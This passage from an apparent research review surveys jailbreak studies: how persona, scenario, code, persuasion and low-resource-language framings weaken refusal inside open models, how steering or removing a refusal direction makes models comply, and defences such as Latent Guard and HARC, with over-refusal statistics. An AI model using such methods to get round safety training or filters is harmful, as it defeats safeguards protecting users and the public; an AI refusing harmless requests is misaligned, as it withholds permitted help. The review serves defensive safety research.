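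Lenient judges may also exaggerate the gain from framing if it makes answers sound more helpful without making them more useful. In the 2025 Wharton study, a model marked each answer yes or no for compliance without checking whether the chemistry was correct. The 2026 study used three levels, so it could separate answers that withheld quantities and temperatures from more complete ones, but according to Dolan, its headline rates include partial compliance. Human raters checked 70 of the conversations and agreed fairly well with the model judge (ρ ≈ 0.73).

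Franco had a panel of five models recheck every apparent success and counted only answers that at least four of them rated harmful. For the persuasive prompts, the panel confirmed 55% of the apparent successes with Opus 4.8, 54% with Fable 5 and 72% with Fable 5.1. The five judges disagreed widely, with the share of rechecked answers they rated harmful across all the attacks ranging from 20.0% to 66.5%. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that role play and structured wrappers had the highest average success rates, but it left out its category for content framing and deception because of a problem with the evaluator.

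## Measurements inside models under framing and code

A harmful answer looks the same whether a cover story hid the harm or gave the model a stronger reason to help. Researchers have tried to tell which happened by measuring the model's activations before and during its answer. In the most detailed studies, role play left the harmfulness signal strong and weakened the refusal signal, while a code disguise left both signals weak. The results also depend on the token at which researchers measure activations, which may explain why some studies seem to disagree.

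### From activations to a score

Scaled to a length of 1, the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests gives the direction $v$:

$$v=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}\rVert}$$

A new request with activations $h$ then gets the score

$$s=h\cdot v$$

which multiplies each number in $h$ by the matching number in $v$ and adds the products. In the earlier example, where the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), $v$ is (1, 0). A request with activations (2.5, 4) scores 2.5, closer to the harmful average of 3 than to the harmless average of 1. Some studies also divide the score by the length of $h$ to get the cosine, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0.53 in this example. A negative cosine means that the activations point away from the direction.

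The refusal direction comes from the same formula but uses activations from a different point in the prompt, as Llorente-Saguer (2026) explains in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*. Each token has its own activations, and chat software adds a few markers after the user's last word to show that the user has finished and the answer should begin. The activations at the last word and at the markers can both draw on the whole request, but they need not contain the same information.

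### Harmfulness before refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, asked whether models represent harm separately from refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the closing markers after the request. They chose these positions because models refused far fewer harmful requests when the markers were missing. The requests were the same with and without the markers, so part of the process that produces a refusal probably happens at the markers.

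They then sorted plain requests into four groups by whether each request was harmful and whether the model refused it. Harmful requests that the model refused formed one reference cluster, and harmless requests that it answered formed another. Measured at the end of the request, the model's mistakes grouped by harmfulness, with harmful requests it answered lying closer to the harmful cluster and harmless requests it refused lying closer to the harmless one. Measured after the markers, they grouped by whether the model refused them.

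Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for this comparison. Both positions might represent harmfulness, and the model might misjudge some requests by the time it reaches the markers. They tested this with steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs. Steering harmless requests along either direction made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse them, so refusals alone couldn't show what each direction represents.

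The reply-inversion test separates the two by making "yes" the right answer for a harmful request. The researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues give these typical results:

| Request | Without steering | Steering along harmfulness | Steering along refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
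| Harmless | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" (direction added) |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" (direction added) |

Adding the harmfulness direction made the model call a harmless request harmful, even though doing so required an agreeable word, not a refusal. Adding the refusal direction made it answer "No" for both harmless and harmful requests, including a harmful one it had correctly identified. The refusal direction therefore seems to make words typical of refusals more likely without making the request seem more harmful. However, "No" is an answer to a question here, so the test does not show that the direction represents a decision to decline a task.

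In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, or an angle of about 84°. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varied more between kinds of risk than the refusal direction did, so a single harmfulness direction is an average that may fit some kinds of risk better than others.

### Reading the harm in a persuasive prompt

Zhao and colleagues also measured jailbreak prompts that used machine-optimized suffixes, persuasion or ready-made templates. The refusal signal was generally low, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of the prompts, as the theory of competing objectives predicts.

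If the harmfulness signal survives persuasion, a filter could use it. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, a filter that checks whether a request's activations lie closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. On persuasive prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to flag unsafe text. Qwen2's activations therefore contained enough evidence of harm for Latent Guard to detect most of these prompts, even though Qwen2 had answered them.

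All the persuasive prompts in that comparison were harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored 100%. But Latent Guard was also good at recognizing harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, so it was not flagging everything. Its advantage disappears on plain requests. When Llorente-Saguer set each filter to flag 1% of harmless requests by mistake, Llama Guard 3 caught 93% of harmful requests and Latent Guard caught 58%. Latent Guard's results depend on the model whose activations it reads, and Llorente-Saguer used different models from Zhao and colleagues.

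The signal also survived fine-tuning that made a model accept harmful requests. Similarly, Llorente-Saguer found that harmful and harmless requests were as easy to separate in publicly available models without the refusal direction as in the originals, and almost as easy in models with no safety training. A model can therefore learn to represent the difference from ordinary text, and safety training may mainly teach it how to respond to that difference. Developers can use the difference without relying on the model's refusal. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) reports that a later filter based on activations outperformed open guard models while using 250 times fewer trainable parameters.

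### A persona, a rewrite and a piece of code

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used the same two positions to compare three jailbreaks. One gave the model a persona, another used a second model to keep rewriting the request, and a third presented the request as code to complete. The researchers took 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to find the directions, then measured jailbreak prompts that had succeeded. These are the patterns in Llama 3.1 8B:

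| Request | Harmfulness at the end of the request | Refusal just before the answer | Harmfulness during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Persona | High | Suppressed | High |
| Automated rewriting | Below zero | Active | High |
| Code | Close to harmless requests | Close to harmless requests | Moderate |

The persona result fits competing objectives, because the harm remained visible in the activations while the refusal signal fell. With code, the model processed a harmful request much as it processed harmless ones, which fits mismatched generalization. But code completion also changes the task, so unfamiliar notation may not be the only cause.

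Rewriting is harder to explain. It pushed the harmfulness score below that of ordinary harmless requests in nearly every layer, and Chua and colleagues suggest that the rewritten requests resembled educational or safety material. The low score may also be partly correct, since rewriting can remove the details that made a request dangerous. The active refusal signal is puzzling too. If this direction governs refusal, the model should have refused, so either something else affected the outcome or the direction measured refusal imperfectly.

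The patterns were less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B. Persona prompts and rewritten prompts both scored moderate to high on harmfulness and refusal, with persona prompts closer to plain harmful requests. Only the code prompts overlapped with harmless ones. The clear three-way split therefore appeared in only one of the two models, while code prompts produced weak signals in both.

Chua and colleagues also averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer. This required a new harmfulness direction, found by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, and a new refusal direction, found by comparing refusals with harmful answers. Both signals were strong during answers to the persona and rewritten prompts. The researchers conclude that the model detects harmful content while writing it, but too late to change its answer.

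By this stage, the model is processing harmful text from its own answer along with the prompt. Any model that separates harmful from harmless text should then show a difference, so a strong signal does not necessarily mean that the model has identified what the user wanted. A filter could still use the signal to stop an answer whose prompt looked harmless.

### Tying refusal to the harmfulness signal

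If a disguise works by separating the two signals, training could tie them together. Chua and colleagues' method, HARC (short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), fine-tunes a model so that harmful prompts activate both directions and harmless prompts activate neither. For a harmful prompt, part of the quantity to minimize is

$$L=\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosines with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and $m$ is a target of 0.5. If a prompt has cosines of 0.4 and −0.1, the loss is 0.1 + 0.6, or 0.7, and most of it comes from the missing refusal signal. Training applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the answer. Two further terms teach the model to write refusals and keep its answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

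The researchers compared HARC with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The persuasion test used Zeng and colleagues' techniques, and the fiction test placed requests inside nested stories. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge the answers. Each cell gives the rates for the original model, the model after ordinary fine-tuning, and the model after HARC, in that order.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
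|---|---|---|
| Attack success: automated rewriting | 47.0% → 4.7% → 6.0% | 74.8% → 15.7% → 14.0% |
| Attack success: persuasion | 65.5% → 3.7% → 1.0% | 72.8% → 27.5% → 4.0% |
| Attack success: nested fiction | 24.5% → 9.0% → 1.0% | 63.7% → 9.0% → 1.0% |
| Attack success: code | 35.0% → 45.5% → 29.0% | 41.7% → 50.5% → 34.0% |
| Over-refusal on harmless requests that sound dangerous | 10.9% → 23.9% → 3.5% | 9.1% → 33.9% → 2.6% |

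HARC nearly eliminated successful attacks that used persuasion or nested fiction but had little effect on those that used code. This is evidence that framing and code exploit different weaknesses. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC can only strengthen a signal that is already present, and there was almost none when requests were disguised as code. But ordinary fine-tuning showed a similar gap and made the models more vulnerable to code, so the gap may also reflect training data that contained plain harmful requests but none disguised as code.

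HARC's clearest advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was fewer refusals of harmless requests. Some other methods made attacks even less successful but caused many more of these refusals. One brought Qwen's average attack success rate down to 1.9%, but the model then refused every prompt in both over-refusal tests. Combining HARC with preference tuning cut the success rate of code attacks on Llama to 6.0% but raised refusals in one of those tests to 19.5%. On Qwen, the combination made code attacks less successful but the other three attacks more successful than they were with HARC alone.

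On the larger Llama 3.1 70B, HARC cut attack success to below 1% for rewriting, persuasion and nested fiction, and from 68.8% to 24.2% for code. The larger improvement on code suggests that bigger models may have more of a signal to strengthen. Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the defence and designed prompts to evade it. They found that someone with access to the model's weights could undo the repair with a little fine-tuning.

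### What role play changes

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) divided role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario, and a suffix with the task, rules and output instructions. They tested four such prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammar and requested output, which makes it less likely that a measured difference between the two reflects the subject or wording alone.

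Averaged over the four prompts, role play reduced refusal rates from 41.0–99.4%, depending on the model and test set, to 0–10.4%. These are not attack success rates, because some responses neither refused the request nor gave a harmful answer.

To see what changed inside the models, Chowdhury and colleagues first subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. They did this without role play, giving a contrast $r$, and with it, giving a contrast $\delta$. They then calculated

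$$\rho=\frac{\delta\cdot r}{r\cdot r}$$

which measures how much of the original contrast remains in its original direction. If $r$ is (2, 0) and $\delta$ is (1.5, 1), then $\rho$ is 3/4, or 0.75. A value near 1 means that role play preserved the contrast, and a value near 0 means that almost none of it remained in that direction.

For requests that the models refused only without role play, the value in later layers was 0.75–0.80 at the request and 0.09–0.14 at the markers that open the answer. The difference between harmful and harmless requests thus remained mostly intact where the user stated them but was much weaker where the answer began. These values come from the three models that could be compared because they still refused some requests under role play.

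When a model still refused, the value at the start of the answer was higher, at 0.26–0.30. Most of the original contrast was missing even then, so a weak contrast does not by itself produce a harmful answer. In some cases the comparison includes few refusals. For example, with one role-play prompt, Llama stopped refusing 453 requests and continued to refuse only four.

For Llama and the Qwen models, the plain prompts included a standard system message (an instruction placed before the conversation), but the role-play prompts did not. This difference may also have contributed to the result in those models. It can't explain the pattern in Gemma, whose prompts had no system message in either case and whose contrast still fell from 0.80 at the request to 0.11 at the start of the answer.

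### Scenario and output instructions together

Chowdhury and colleagues next tested all eight combinations of persona, scenario and suffix with the same system message. Adding the scenario to a prompt that already had the suffix raised the rate of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points. Adding the suffix to a prompt that already had the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. The scenario and suffix each had a smaller effect without the other. Adding a persona to both raised the rate by a further 12.4 points.

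These figures also imply that the suffix alone produced 15.3 points more harmful answers than the scenario alone, since adding the missing part to either one gives the same prompt. Much of the apparent effect of a fictional role may therefore come from instructions about the answer. Wei and colleagues had attributed the success of similar output instructions to competing objectives. A test that compares a plain request with a complete role-play prompt can't separate the effect of the role from that of the instructions.

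To test whether the internal changes affect behaviour, the researchers edited activations at the start of the answer without changing the prompt. Restoring the missing contrast under role play raised the refusal rate to 100% in the best settings. When they removed the contrast from plain harmful requests, as many as 96.8% were no longer refused. These experiments were exploratory, because the researchers built and tested the edits on the same requests.

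A stricter test used 258 pairs of requests that were not used to construct the edits. The researchers calculated the average change in activations caused by adding a scenario or a suffix, then reversed that change. The table shows the change in harmful answers when the prompt had both a scenario and a suffix but no persona.

| Model | Reversing the scenario's effect | Reversing the suffix's effect |
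|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −54.5 points | −29.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −71.7 points | −33.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −36.5 points | −10.9 points |
| Qwen3 14B | −13.2 points | −35.0 points |

The same kind of edit gave less consistent results when the prompt included a persona. Reversing the scenario's effect still reduced harmful answers by 68.1 points in Gemma but made almost no difference in Qwen3. An edit designed for one role-play prompt may therefore fail when the surrounding text changes.

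To find the components responsible in Llama, the researchers replaced the outputs of a few attention heads, which carry information between tokens, with the outputs from the same prompt without the scenario. This reduced harmful answers by 56.2 points, and replacing the outputs of randomly chosen heads did not reproduce the effect. Putting these heads' outputs from the prompt with the scenario into the prompt without it increased harmful answers by only 20.5 points. These heads influence the response but are only part of the mechanism.

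It is less clear what the heads respond to. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the heads distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing it. Swapping in head outputs from a prompt that asked for analysis did reduce harmful answers. But swapping head outputs between two differently worded requests for analysis also changed the results, so the heads may have responded partly to wording.

Reversing the scenario's effect increased refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The edited directions therefore increased refusal in general and did not restore the models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Refusal rates also don't fully measure how the edits affected helpfulness. With one of the role-play prompts, Gemma's answers to harmless requests were incoherent, repetitive or irrelevant about 82% of the time before the edit. After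 the edit, Gemma refused nearly all of these requests but gave useful help more often, because many refusals included safe suggestions.

Model judges labelled the answers, and people did not check a representative sample. The largest effects would remain even if many labels were wrong: at least 145 of 516 would have to change to erase the 56.2-point reduction from replacing the heads. Most of the requests reserved for the test had also appeared in the researchers' earlier analyses, so the test was not fully independent.

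### When the harmfulness signal falls too

An earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024), seems to contradict the results for role play. It examined 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests on four open models. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks reduced the harmfulness signal itself. These jailbreaks included personas, fiction and requests for JSON, so the reduction was not limited to unfamiliar notation.

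The conflict may arise because Ball and colleagues read the activations at the marker that ends the user's turn, where Zhao and colleagues later found that activations mainly encode refusal. A persona that weakened only the refusal signal could therefore have appeared to weaken the harmfulness signal. Ball and colleagues knew of early evidence that this marker encodes refusal, and repeated the analysis with activations averaged over the whole prompt. The harmfulness signal still fell, but by less in three of the four models. The choice of token probably explains some but not all of the disagreement.

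The size of the reduction in the harmfulness signal also did not reliably predict whether a jailbreak worked. Jailbreaks that hid a request among unrelated writing tasks reduced the signal most but did not have the highest success rates. One persona prompt lowered it only slightly in Qwen1.5 14B but succeeded about 97% of the time. Ball and colleagues suggest that a model may detect the harm but still not refuse, either because safety training does not connect detection to refusal in that context or because following instructions takes priority.

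Ball and colleagues also looked for a mechanism that different jailbreaks share. For each type, they averaged the change in activations between plain requests and their disguised versions. They then subtracted this average from the model's activations on prompts that had succeeded, including other types of jailbreak. This reduced the success rate from 100% to less than 14%, while subtracting a random change of the same size left it between 57% and 71%. Subtracting the changes calculated from JSON prompts reduced it to 7% or less.

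This suggests that JSON and role play share something in how they affect these models internally. But one of the two JSON prompts also included a pretext, which could explain part of the similarity. And if the measurements combine harmfulness with refusal, disguises that weaken either signal will appear to share a mechanism. Separate measurements at the request and at the markers would be needed to tell whether JSON leaves the harm visible, as the persona did for Chua and colleagues, or hides it, as code did.

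In the 2026 version of the study, Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction from each average change before subtracting that change. The intervention then worked less well in Vicuna 13B, where the jailbreak success rate rose from 2.3% to 48.0%, and in Qwen1.5 14B, where it rose from 0.1% to 29.6%. Both rates were still lower than after subtracting a random change. A fall in the measured harmfulness signal therefore explains much of the shared effect in these models, but something else contributes. In MPT 7B, removing the direction made almost no difference.

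### Small models and straight lines

Most of these measurements come from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, some of which date from 2023. Outside researchers can't repeat them on the strongest commercial models because the methods require access to activations. Chua and colleagues extended their work to models of about 70 billion parameters, but most of the results they report at that size concern behaviour. The experiments also test few disguises. They include only one code attack, which can't represent every use of code, and none of them enforced a JSON schema that left no room for a refusal.

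These directions are simplifications. Llorente-Saguer compared reading the activations at the final marker with taking the highest value of each number across all the prompt's tokens. In the same layer, the two methods gave harm directions about 73° apart, although both separated harmful from harmless requests well. A direction can therefore detect harmful requests well without being the feature that determines the model's response. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) treats harmfulness as a space with many directions for different kinds of harm, so a request that scores low along one average direction may still contain harm that another direction would reveal.

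A direction may also reflect accidental differences between the harmful and harmless requests in the test data. Llorente-Saguer noticed that every harmful request in AdvBench ended with a full stop, while almost none of the harmless requests in the comparison set did. A rule based only on punctuation could therefore separate the two sets almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before taking any measurements. Chowdhury and colleagues reduced accidental differences more generally by matching each harmful request with a similar harmless one.

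Models that reason before answering complicate these measurements further. Chowdhury and colleagues ran Qwen3 with its reasoning turned off in their main experiments. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that written reasoning disrupted simple steering of refusal in a small DeepSeek model. With reasoning on, a signal measured just before the first word may predict the final answer less reliably, because the model can write many tokens of reasoning in between.

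## Measurements inside models across languages

Researchers disagree about whether models usually fail to detect harm in low-resource languages or detect it and still don't refuse. In languages a model handles moderately well, its activations usually still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but less clearly than in English and often too weakly to produce a refusal. In the languages it handles worst, this separation can almost disappear, and the model may not be able to interpret the request at all.

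### One refusal direction for many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether refusal works the same way in every language. They built a dataset, PolyRefuse, by using Google Translate to translate English prompts into 13 other languages. The harmful prompts come from AdvBench and two similar collections, and the harmless ones come from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

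Removing the refusal direction found in English made models comply with more harmful requests in every language tested. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, compliance in Yoruba rose from 57% to 87%. Directions found in German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, and the directions for different languages were nearly parallel. The models therefore seem to use the same refusal mechanism across languages, so it is puzzling that they refuse much less often in some languages than in others.

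Wang and colleagues blame poor separation between harmful and harmless requests, which they measured with the silhouette score. For one request, the score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance from its activations to those of its own group (harmful or harmless) and $b$ is the average distance to the other group. An average near 1 means two tight, distant clusters, and an average near 0 means that the clusters overlap.

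| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: compliance | Llama 3.1 8B: separation | Qwen2.5 7B: compliance | Qwen2.5 7B: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 9.6% | 0.39 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 13.5% | 0.24 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 21.0% | 0.21 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 14.9% | 0.20 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 74.0% | 0.29 |

The separation between harmful and harmless requests is clearest in English, but the separation scores don't explain well how often models comply with harmful requests. Llama separates the two groups less clearly in German than in Yoruba, yet it complied with 3.5% of harmful requests in German and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful requests in Yoruba form a tight cluster, which raises the score even though the cluster lies close to the harmless one.

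In the team's plots, the harmful requests that got through lay between the harmful requests that the models refused and the harmless ones, so translation seems to have moved them only part of the way towards the harmless ones. The researchers also calculated the average difference in activations between the requests that got through and the harmful ones that were refused. Subtracting this difference from the activations of the requests that had got through made the models refuse nearly all of them, and adding it to the activations of the refused requests let 20–70% through.

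These measurements come from the markers after the user's request, in the layer where removing the direction stopped the most refusals. Wang and colleagues describe their analysis as "downstream" of the point where the model identifies harm, so weak separation in these measurements doesn't show whether the model recognized the harm earlier.

### A readable signal that falls short

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They classed a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl. The low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource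 ones. In the low-resource languages, Gemma refused 70.3%, Llama 32.5% and Qwen 28.8%.

The researchers found a harmfulness direction using ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in other languages. They measured separation by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages and far above chance even for the weakest low-resource results. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages.

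This result is compatible with the poor separation Wang and colleagues found, even though the two studies share three models and many prompts. The silhouette score uses distances across thousands of dimensions, most of which may be unrelated to harm. AUC uses only the order of requests along one direction, so two groups can overlap in most dimensions and still be easy to tell apart along that direction.

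An invented example shows how a model can separate requests well and still refuse few of them. Suppose harmfulness scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the model refuses any request that scores above 1.5. Harmful requests in English average 3.0, so the model refuses 98% of them. In a low-resource language, harmful requests average 1.2 and harmless ones average −0.8. The AUC is

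$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.2-(-0.8)}{0.7\sqrt{2}}\right)\approx 0.98$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The two groups barely overlap, yet the model refuses only 33% of the harmful requests, because most of them score below 1.5. With a threshold of 0.2, halfway between the two averages, it would refuse 92% of the harmful requests and 8% of the harmless ones. Its representation of the requests would be the same as before.

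Aziz and colleagues tested this idea by adding the harmfulness direction to the models' activations in increasing amounts. This restored many refusals, and lower-resource languages needed more of it to reach their highest refusal rate.

### Recalibrating with a few examples

Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations from high-resource languages, because a language model itself has no threshold that a developer can lower. They then adjusted the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. When the classifier flags a request as harmful, the software adds the harmfulness direction while the model answers; otherwise, it removes that direction.

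They measured success by selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. Their method reached 54.5 percentage points in the low-resource languages, compared with 33.6 for CAST and 6.8 for AdaSteer, two earlier steering methods given the same data. The unmodified models average 34.0, so CAST barely changed selectivity. AdaSteer reduced it by making the models refuse more than half of the harmless requests.

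| Model | Unmodified | High-resource data only | With 32 examples of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Qwen and Gemma improved even without examples in the target language, but Llama got worse until the researchers added them. This suggests that the scores shift by different amounts in different models, so one correction may not suit every model.

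The repair was incomplete. With the added examples, the models refused 67.2% of harmful requests and 12.7% of harmless ones. Classifier errors caused 94% of the remaining failures in Gemma, but in Qwen the classifier had correctly flagged 68% of the requests that the model still failed to refuse. A low threshold can't fix those cases, and the fault may lie in a step after detection. The added direction may also have been too weak, because Aziz and colleagues used one strength per model even though low-resource languages had needed more.

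The refusal rates are approximate. Human annotators checked 600 of the labels assigned by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, and agreed with 92.5%. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, the judge had counted a refusal where the human had not, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower. The judge also counted garbled or irrelevant answers as failures to refuse, so the 56% of requests in low-resource languages that the models didn't refuse include some that got no useful answer.

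### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Everyday instructions differ from harmful requests in topic as well as harmfulness, so a direction that separates the two may still misclassify a harmless question about a dangerous subject.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained classifiers on English activations and tested them in nine other languages. They first compared harmful requests from AdvBench with Alpaca's everyday instructions. They then used XSTest, a set that contrasts unsafe requests with safe ones that sound similar. These are the AUC values for Qwen2.5 7B:

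| Language | Everyday harmless requests | Harmless requests that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed much the same pattern. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm degrades in low-resource languages, so the problem is more than a badly placed threshold. In Amharic, the English-trained classifier did little better than guessing.

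Suppose that, in the invented example, harmless requests that sound dangerous average 0.6 in the low-resource language, with the same standard deviation as before. The AUC for separating them from harmful requests is then only 0.73. The model refuses 10% of them at the original threshold of 1.5, but 72% at the recalibrated threshold of 0.2. A correction that looks selective on everyday instructions could therefore make the model refuse many harmless medical or legal questions. Aziz and colleagues' results don't rule this out, because even their tests on other sets of harmful prompts used harmless prompts from PolyRefuse or translations of them.

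Balani and Panda's two tests also use different harmful requests, not just different harmless ones, and their classifiers read different layers. Some XSTest prompts depend on English double meanings, such as "killing" a computer process, which translation can lose. But overall translation quality doesn't explain the whole drop. Telugu and Vietnamese did about equally well when the researchers translated the prompts back into English, yet the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. The drop also tended to be larger in languages whose words the model splits into more tokens, but with nine languages, Balani and Panda couldn't separate the effect of this splitting from that of the amount of training data.

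Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, also used closely matched requests, but trained a separate classifier for each language. They paired each of 385 AdvBench requests with a harmless one of the same structure and length, and translated both into 17 languages. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the classifiers reached an AUC of at least 0.85 from early layers onwards. In Yoruba and Zulu, AUC fell towards chance in later layers.

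A classifier trained on Swahili may thus detect harm in Swahili requests even when one trained on English struggles. But the tests also differ in difficulty. Ifebi and colleagues made each twin by replacing the harmful phrase with a benign one, so a classifier could succeed by recognizing individual words. In XSTest, alarming words can appear in both harmful and harmless requests, so telling the requests apart depends more on the meaning of the whole sentence.

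Ifebi and colleagues describe most failures as mixed, meaning that the harmfulness signal is weakened and does not activate the refusal direction enough. They found no case in which the harmfulness signal was strong enough but something else suppressed refusal. Translation therefore differs from Chua and colleagues' persona prompts, which suppressed only refusal.

*Minionese* also covers requests that mix languages or change script, and attributes their success to separate mechanisms. The main activation measurements cover only ordinary translation, so those explanations rest largely on how the models behaved, and some of that behaviour is odd. Converting Scottish Gaelic to Latin letters, for example, should change little because it already uses them, yet the success rate of attacks on Qwen fell from 90% to zero. A problem with the converted text or the scoring seems more likely than a real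 gain in safety.

### The languages with the least data

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the original PolyRefuse. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested Qwen2.5 14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

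Results in Belarusian were much like those in English. Removing the English refusal direction raised compliance to nearly 100%, and adding it cut compliance to 1%. Adding the direction still left compliance at 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The silhouette scores followed a similar order: 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir. Poor separation therefore fits the failures better in this model than in Wang and colleagues' results for Llama.

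Ivanova also tested directions found in the new languages. The Belarusian direction worked well on most of the others, but Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably control refusal in any language. The evidence for Bashkir is fairly strong, since removing its direction raised compliance in English only from 4.9% to 5.9%. The conclusion is too strong for Tajik, because removing its direction raised compliance to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian. The Tajik direction must therefore share something with the directions that control refusal in those two languages.

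The method may also partly explain why a direction looks weak. Wang and colleagues' procedure, which Ivanova followed, keeps only harmful prompts that show some sign of triggering a refusal. Few such prompts may exist in a language where the model complies about 90% of the time, and an average over few examples is noisy. The Bashkir direction also resembled the English one more closely in later layers than in the layer used for the test, so testing a single layer may miss a signal that the two languages share.

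*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* measured how much of the English contrast between harmful and harmless requests remained in its original direction when the requests were in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili. It used the same kind of ratio as Chowdhury and colleagues' study of role play. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5, the ratio was below 10%, and often negative, for every language except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%.

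That exception roughly matches Aziz and colleagues' results. Their Llama model refused 38.6% of harmful requests and 0.8% of harmless ones in Swahili, but 9.8% and 7.0% in Amharic. The model could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones when refusing in Swahili, but its refusals in Amharic had little to do with harm.

In the African-language study, literal translations and locally adapted requests differed from harmless requests in very similar ways inside the models, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996 between the two contrasts. The researchers take this as a sign that the models encode the concepts but don't connect them to refusal. However, they calculated both contrasts by subtracting the same average for harmless requests, so any peculiarity of the harmless set would make the two look more alike. The researchers warn that their evidence is only correlational, and that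 splitting words into many fragments may distort the measurements, especially in Amharic.

### Requests the model doesn't understand

Some of these failures may come from poor comprehension rather than from safety training. A model that doesn't understand a request can't recognize that it is harmful. In the African-language study, native speakers saw models copy the prompt, repeat themselves or switch languages, particularly in Twi and Amharic. But Mistral also gave a coherent harmful answer in Swahili, so poor comprehension doesn't explain every failure.

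*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) checked comprehension separately. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters correctly identified the aim of 99.2% of requests in English, but only 10.0–48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in those languages. More answers failed to carry out the request, but refusals did not increase.

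The drop came from requests that the models hadn't understood. After the researchers left out requests for copyrighted text, the rate of harmful answers to the misunderstood requests fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the lower-resource languages. For requests that the models did understand, the rate was about the same, at 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the lower-resource languages. The study tested comprehension and harm in separate outputs, so it shows an association rather than a cause. It still suggests that researchers should check whether a model can restate a request before treating a weak harmfulness signal as a failure of safety training.

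### How far the findings agree

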